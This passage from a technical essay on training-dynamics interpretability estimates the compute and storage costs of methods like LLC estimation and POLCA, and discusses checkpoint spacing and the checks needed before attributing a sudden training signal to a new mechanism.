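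Finding the directions can take more compute than measuring the slopes. The usual algorithms multiply the Hessian by one vector after another, and each product takes about 12N operations per token. If a direction takes 30 products on 100,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 180 forward passes over those tokens. Under the same assumptions, measuring the slopes in the Wikipedia experiment of Kangaslahti and colleagues would take about a quarter of the training compute, and finding the directions would take about twice the training compute. Each direction is also as large as the model, so storing 50 of them for Pythia-1B would take 100 GB.

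Someone also has to read the clusters. Reading three clusters in each of the 26 directions kept for Wikipedia would take six and a half hours at five minutes per cluster.

### The bill for the LLC

Estimating the LLC takes many gradient computations. If the sampler runs 4 chains of 200 steps on batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it processes 4 × 200 × 32 × 1,024 = 26.2 million tokens, at 6N operations each. One estimate therefore takes as much compute as about 790 passes, or 13 minutes on the example GPU.

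Published settings range widely:

| Model | Chains | Steps per chain | Sequences per batch | Sequences in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 4 | 200 | 32 | 25,600 |
| Two-layer language model | 20 | 200 | 100 | 400,000 |
| Transformers for linear regression | 8 | 4,000 | 1,024 | 32.8 million |
| Language model on bracket strings | 2 | 210 | 8 | 3,360 |
| Pythia-14M, for a related measure | 4 | 5,500 | 16 | 352,000 |

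The two-layer model comes from Hoogland and colleagues. Each estimate processed 410 million tokens, or 8% of the 5.1 billion in the training run, so estimates every 100 steps should take 40 times as much compute as training. They report a similar factor of 33, with about 200 GPU-hours for the estimates and 6 for training.

Carroll and colleagues needed only about one TPU-hour per training run, despite the long chains in the third row, because their regression transformers are small and the sequences short. They discarded the first 2,500 of every 4,000 steps to let the chains settle. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) went to the other extreme, with strings of only 128 tokens. An estimate for the full model takes about 13 passes, and the paper's grid contains 49,588 estimates, most of them presumably for parts of the model.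 The paper averages over all steps, including the nominal burn-in, which probably makes the estimates too low because every chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero.

The last row comes from *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which used the same kind of sampling to measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data. The experiments ran on 16 to 40 H200 GPUs at once, but the researchers did not log the hours.

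Sampling only one attention head's weights takes less compute per step. The backward pass can stop at that head and skip the gradients of all other weights, so a step takes between 2N and 4N operations per token. But each head needs its own estimate, so covering the 144 components in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability* takes between 48 and 96 times as much compute as one estimate for the whole model with the same settings.

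Calibration takes additional time. Trying every combination of five step sizes and four localisation strengths on three checkpoints takes 60 estimates, or 13 hours in the example. The RMSProp sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested should reduce that time because it works over a wider range of step sizes. Exact calculation would remove the need for calibration, but the method in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) applies to models with two parameters.

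### How close together must checkpoints be?

More computation can't recover what happened between two checkpoints. If a transition lasts L steps and checkpoints are s steps apart, with s larger than L, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the transition is L/s. To guarantee k checkpoints inside it, s can be at most L/k. Measuring every 20 steps, as in POLCA's addition experiment, puts five measurements inside a 100-step transition. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the chance of getting one inside is 10%. Two successive transitions look like one unless a checkpoint falls between them, which is guaranteed only if the pause between them lasts at least s steps.

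If later transitions take longer, checkpoints can be spaced further apart as training goes on. Suppose every transition lasts half as long as the training before it, for example from step 1,000 to 1,500. Saving five checkpoints during each transition then requires each checkpoint's step number to be 1.5^(1/5), or about 1.084, times the previous one. At that spacing, 90 checkpoints cover steps 100 to 143,000. Even spacing would require about 14,000 checkpoints to cover the earliest transitions as closely. Widening the gaps doesn't work if short transitions also happen late in training.

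Storage limits how many checkpoints researchers keep. Hoogland and colleagues saved their small model every 10 steps, or 5,000 times, which takes about 67 GB at 4 bytes per weight. Saving a 1-billion-weight model 5,000 times would take 10 TB even at 2 bytes per weight. Hoogland and colleagues did most of their analysis at intervals of 100 steps, though, and they list the interval among the choices that affect where stage boundaries appear.

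A developer can record losses, the signal that takes the least compute, during training without saving extra checkpoints. A Pythia training step uses about 2 million tokens, so computing the losses on 100,000 tokens takes 1.6% of the compute of a step. Doing this every 20 steps would add less than 0.1% to training time, while an LLC estimate every 20 steps would add about 60%.

### What the public suites allow

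Most researchers have to use checkpoints that someone else chose to release. Pythia is still among the best sources, with 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, as *LensLapse* (2026) notes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) adds that there are also nine training runs with different random seeds, which help to separate a regular transition from an accident of one run. He and colleagues compared the suites available in 2026:

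| Suite | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens) |
| Olmo 3 | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | First one after the start at step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps (94 billion tokens) |

In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If they formed in the same window in Pythia, TinyLlama and SmolLM3, Pythia would have one or two checkpoints there and the other two would have none. Pythia also has only one public checkpoint, at step 1,000, between step 512 and about step 1,600, when its unembedding matrix reorganises most.

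Researchers often use fewer checkpoints than they have. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of Pythia's 154, spaced 10,000 steps apart after step 3,000. *Start Making Sense(s)* used all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model but only 20 of the 410-million-weight model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, so its results can show the order of skills that emerge far apart but little about how suddenly each one appeared.

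*SwaFlow* (2026) lets researchers fill in wide gaps between checkpoints. This suite of flow language models, which learn to recover text from noise, includes 386 full training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart, and the order of the training data. Researchers can resume training from a full state, so they can rerun an interesting stretch and save more often. The time this takes depends on the size of the gap. For a 1-billion-weight model on the example GPU, rerunning 1,000 Pythia steps would take about 17 hours, and rerunning 40 billion tokens would take two weeks.

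### An order for running them

The table gives approximate costs per checkpoint for the 1-billion-weight example. One pass is a forward pass over 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Passes | Storage | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token losses | 1 | 0.4 MB | Reading clusters |
| Full logits | 1 | 10 GB | Disk space |
| CKA map, one layer, 10,000 tokens | 0.1 | 41 MB | Checking for outliers |
| Linear probe, 10,000 examples | 2 | 41 MB | Labels |
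| POLCA, 50 directions | 150, plus 180 per new direction | 2 GB per direction | Closely spaced checkpoints |
| LLC, 4 chains of 200 steps | 790 | Almost none | Calibration |
| Sparse autoencoder, 300 million tokens | 3,600 | 1.2 TB if stored | Interpreting features |

These costs suggest the following order:

1. Record per-token losses at every available checkpoint and keep some activations from the same runs. For 154 checkpoints this takes under three minutes of computation and about 50 minutes of downloading. For the smaller Pythia models, *LensLapse* lets a researcher browse predictions layer by layer in a web browser before writing any code.
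2. Compute distances between outputs, CKA maps and any probes with ready-made labels.
3. Calibrate the LLC sampler and estimate the LLC at about 15 checkpoints, which takes some 16 hours in total. This is worth doing even if the cheaper signals are flat, because two stages of the regression transformer hardly showed in its loss.
4. Where a signal changes, obtain closer checkpoints by resuming training, and repeat the cheap measurements on them.
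5. Fit a crosscoder to a few checkpoints on either side of the change, or run POLCA across it if the new checkpoints are close enough.

The first step can miss a rare mechanism if the text contains too few examples of it to form a cluster. A mechanism that matters for one token in 10,000 affects only about ten of the 100,000 tokens. Recording losses on 10 million tokens would give about 1,000 examples. This would take 100 passes per checkpoint, which is still only an eighth of the compute needed for one LLC estimate.

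## What shows that a signal comes from a new mechanism?

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, a sudden change in a signal may not come from a new mechanism. Five other explanations are common enough to check each time:

| Other explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate changed | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint with a different schedule | The change moves with the schedule |
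| The weights grew | Rescale the later logits to their earlier size | The change disappears |
| The model saw unusual data | Repeat the stretch with other data, or the same data in another order | The change moves or disappears |
| The metric has a threshold | Score the same outputs with a continuous metric | The change becomes gradual |
| The model began to use an old mechanism differently | Test the mechanism's parts at earlier checkpoints | They already worked before the change |

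A turn in trajectory PCA needs a further check, because a random walk also turns.

### Learning rate, weight growth and data order

Lowering the learning rate can make the loss drop immediately, even if the network learns nothing new at that point. According to *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), a lower rate makes the weights bounce less between the steep sides of the loss valley, which reveals progress they had already made along its floor. The timing of such a drop therefore depends on the learning rate schedule and doesn't show when the network learned something.

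A signal can also change faster because the weights are temporarily moving faster. Plotting the signal against the distance the weights have moved removes this effect. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, whose loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. They plotted the loss against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of their path, and the drop stayed abrupt in all three plots. The path length was approximate because they estimated it from saved checkpoints.

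Larger weights can improve the loss without changing which token the model ranks first. If the final layer's weights double, so do all the logits. With only two plausible tokens, if the correct one's logit starts 1 higher, doubling raises its probability from 73% to 88%. Dividing the later checkpoint's logits by a constant undoes this. Such growth should also affect most tokens, so it can't explain an improvement limited to repeated names.

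The training data can make an ability appear and disappear repeatedly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The model could continue the pattern or do the arithmetic. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A researcher with only the last two checkpoints might conclude that the model had just learned to subtract.

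Wen and colleagues tested several explanations for the model's switching between arithmetic and pattern-matching. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, so the evaluation was not generally noisy. The switching remained when they measured probabilities instead of accuracy. One more training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't remove it. They then continued training on data from stretches where the original run had moved towards either arithmetic or pattern-matching. The model moved the same way as in the original run, but it kept switching when trained on randomly chosen data.

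The paper suggests that existing circuits compete and recent data determines which one controls the output. The quick recovery makes this plausible, but the experiments measured only behaviour. Looking for the arithmetic circuit inside the checkpoint that scored 0% would be a more direct test.

### Metrics and repeated seeds

In the best-known argument about thresholds, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the choice of metric, such as requiring every token of an answer to be right. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of exact matches, the sudden gains became gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.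 The same reasoning applies to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as a model trains for longer.

A small test can create a false threshold too. If a model has an independent 30% chance of getting each of an answer's five tokens right, it gets about 0.24% of answers right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues added test questions, they found above-chance accuracy in models that had seemed unable to do the task.

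Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, that still show jumps under continuous metrics.

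The survey also criticises the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps, which divides the total change in score by the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring models. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the measure is only 85/10 = 8.5, below the cut-off for a sudden ability. The median ignores the size of the final 70-point jump.

Even a jump that passes other checks can have an uninteresting cause. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that scores on the MMLU exam set jump once a model learns the multiple-choice format. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump also persists when the prompt and the subset of test data change. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a new mechanism, because the mechanism may improve gradually.

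Zhao and colleagues also show that one run per model is not enough, because similar runs can differ in whether they learn something at all. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a small language model with random weights, then retrained the model 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some runs scored near 0% and others at least 25%, the level of guessing. The two groups were also distinct when measured by loss.

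Researchers should compare training runs with different seeds one by one, because averaging over runs can hide jumps, as averaging over tokens can. Repeating training with new seeds cannot rule out a learning-rate effect if all the runs use the same schedule. A new seed often changes both the starting weights and the data order, so separating their effects requires changing one at a time.

### Measuring a circuit before it shows

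A progress measure tracks a mechanism's parts directly, which helps distinguish a new mechanism from an old one in a new use. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive the measure from the mechanism in the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

The classic example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113 and worked out how it adds. The network treats numbers as angles:

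1. The embedding represents each number a by sin(wₖa) and cos(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network mainly uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and multi-layer perceptron combine the two numbers using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. This sum is largest when c is the correct answer.

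One frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.9985. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues turned these two tests into progress measures. The restricted loss is calculated using only the parts of the logits that belong to the circuit, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. The excluded loss is calculated with those parts removed, on the training sums only, and it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

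| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore formed most of the circuit before its test loss improved. The sudden improvement came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Dating the circuit by test accuracy would put its formation thousands of epochs too late. Data order can't explain the improvement, because every training step used all the training sums.

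Because these measures were found by working backwards from the finished network, they would miss a circuit that used other frequencies and disappeared before training ended. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures are specific to this task, and that they can't predict when a network will generalise.

### Dating the parts separately

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) extends this approach to a circuit with two main parts. A two-layer transformer is given assignments such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, then has to calculate b + 19 modulo 59. A modified induction circuit looks up the value of b, and the last multi-layer perceptron adds the numbers.

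One measure sends the correct numbers straight to the adder, bypassing the lookup, and checks all 3,481 possible sums. Others check whether attention reaches the right variables and values. Together they give three dates:

- During the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add numbers given directly.
- Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the lookup began to work reliably, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped.
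- Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, accuracy jumped on sums with variables in positions that the training data had excluded. The lookup had previously failed when b was the second number.

The adder already worked before the second date, so that jump came from a new lookup feeding the existing adder. The third jump looks more like a repair to the existing lookup than a new mechanism. Accuracy rose all three times, so it can't distinguish these cases on its own.

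A second run had the same jumps at different times, and its late problem involved the variable k as the first number. The order of the jumps may be general, but their timing and the affected variable seem to vary by chance between runs. Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in detail in only one run.

### Changing what the network can learn

Even knowing exactly when two changes happened during training doesn't show that one caused the other, because both may have a common cause. A researcher can test this by preventing one change and checking whether the other still happens.

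Chen and colleagues did this with syntactic attention structure, the tendency of some attention heads in BERT to focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "builds" to "nests". For each type of grammatical relation, they took the best head and measured how often the word it attended to most was the correct partner.

The structure appeared abruptly at the start of the loss drop. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, rose sharply later in the same drop. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics. But models with more of this structure were not better at grammar in a comparison of 25 finished BERT models. That comparison is weak, because their average BLiMP scores differed by only about one percentage point.

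They then trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Training | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
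| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the abrupt gain in the grammar score did not occur. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, because promoting the structure raised the loss more than suppressing it did, without lowering the grammar score. When they suppressed the structure for different lengths of time, it formed at different points in training, and the gain in grammar still came after it.

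The claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is a little too strong. The suppressed models still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned some grammar another way. The penalty may also have blocked more than syntax, since grammatically related words are often close together. Penalising attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would be a useful control.

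In another case, blocking the mechanism left the ability intact. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads formed just as models improved at using context, and proposed that the heads produced much of in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-weight model with a loss that excluded the 31.7% of tokens that induction could predict. This greatly reduced the training incentive to learn copying.

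After 5,000 steps, the model whose training ignored selected tokens completed 13.3% of repeated random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored. The first model still learned tasks that require new answers, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% with normal training. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored higher than the normally trained model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability to do these tasks at similar times.

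The match in timing therefore suggested too broad a role for induction heads. They matter for copying, but this other kind of in-context learning doesn't seem to depend on their sudden formation. Some weaker induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't show that this learning can happen without any.

Removing a component from a trained network may hurt performance only because the rest of the network has adapted to it, even if the network could have learned the task without it. Experiments that prevent the component from forming during training test whether the network needs it to learn the task, although the network may then learn a substitute.

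Researchers can also supply part of a mechanism from the start. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed parts of the induction circuit at their correct behaviour throughout training. The three parts it identified are the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying. When the network had to learn only the matching or only the copying, with the other two parts supplied, the loss showed no comparable sudden drop.

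In a simplified version of the paper's model, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², where a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts. Gradient descent increases a at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9. Each part improves slowly until the others work, so all three improve together after a long plateau. A sudden change can therefore mark the completion of several parts, even if none of them would change abruptly by itself.

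### When no signal appears

A flat signal is weak evidence that no new mechanism formed. In the modular-addition network, training and test loss both stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while the circuit grew. The BERT models with suppressed structure got better at using different lengths of context in a series of jumps, yet their validation loss looked smooth.

The test text may also contain no relevant examples. If a mechanism matters for one token in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 tokens.

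Interventions can also fail to reveal a mechanism. In the induction-head experiments, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads together could do the same job. When the experimenters removed all the other second-layer heads, the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

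A negative result is stronger evidence when the method is more sensitive. Suppose half of the stretches examined contain a new mechanism, and the method falsely flags 5% of the others. If it detects 80% of new mechanisms, a stretch without a flag has an 83% chance of containing none. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 54%, barely above the 50% before the test.

A researcher could estimate the method's sensitivity in a real run by adding text that follows an invented rule during a known stretch of training, then checking whether the method flags the point where the model learns the rule. Repeating this with rarer rules would show how small a change the method can detect.

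### Evidence for each kind of claim

A claim that a new mechanism formed between two checkpoints needs four kinds of evidence:

1. A description of the mechanism that is specific enough to measure, including which components it uses, what they compute and on which inputs.
2. A measure of those components that changes between the checkpoints in several runs, after checks for the other explanations.
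3. Interventions at both checkpoints that affect the output as predicted at the later one but not the earlier one. The Sokoban interventions used only the finished agent, so they could not date its use of plans.
4. If the claim is that the mechanism caused an ability to develop, a training run that prevents the mechanism and loses the ability, with a control that interferes equally with something else.

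The fourth often requires too much compute on large models. Without it, a researcher can still claim that the network began to use a mechanism, but not that the ability required the mechanism.

A researcher who claims that nothing new formed has to state the limits of that claim. For example, they might claim that between two checkpoints, the network formed no mechanism that changes the loss by more than 0.5 nats on at least 1% of a given kind of text. To support this, they need enough test examples, measurements of both the network's internals and its outputs, and a test showing that their methods detect planted changes of that size. Showing that one particular mechanism is absent is easier, because the researcher can choose inputs that require it and check whether another mechanism does the same job.
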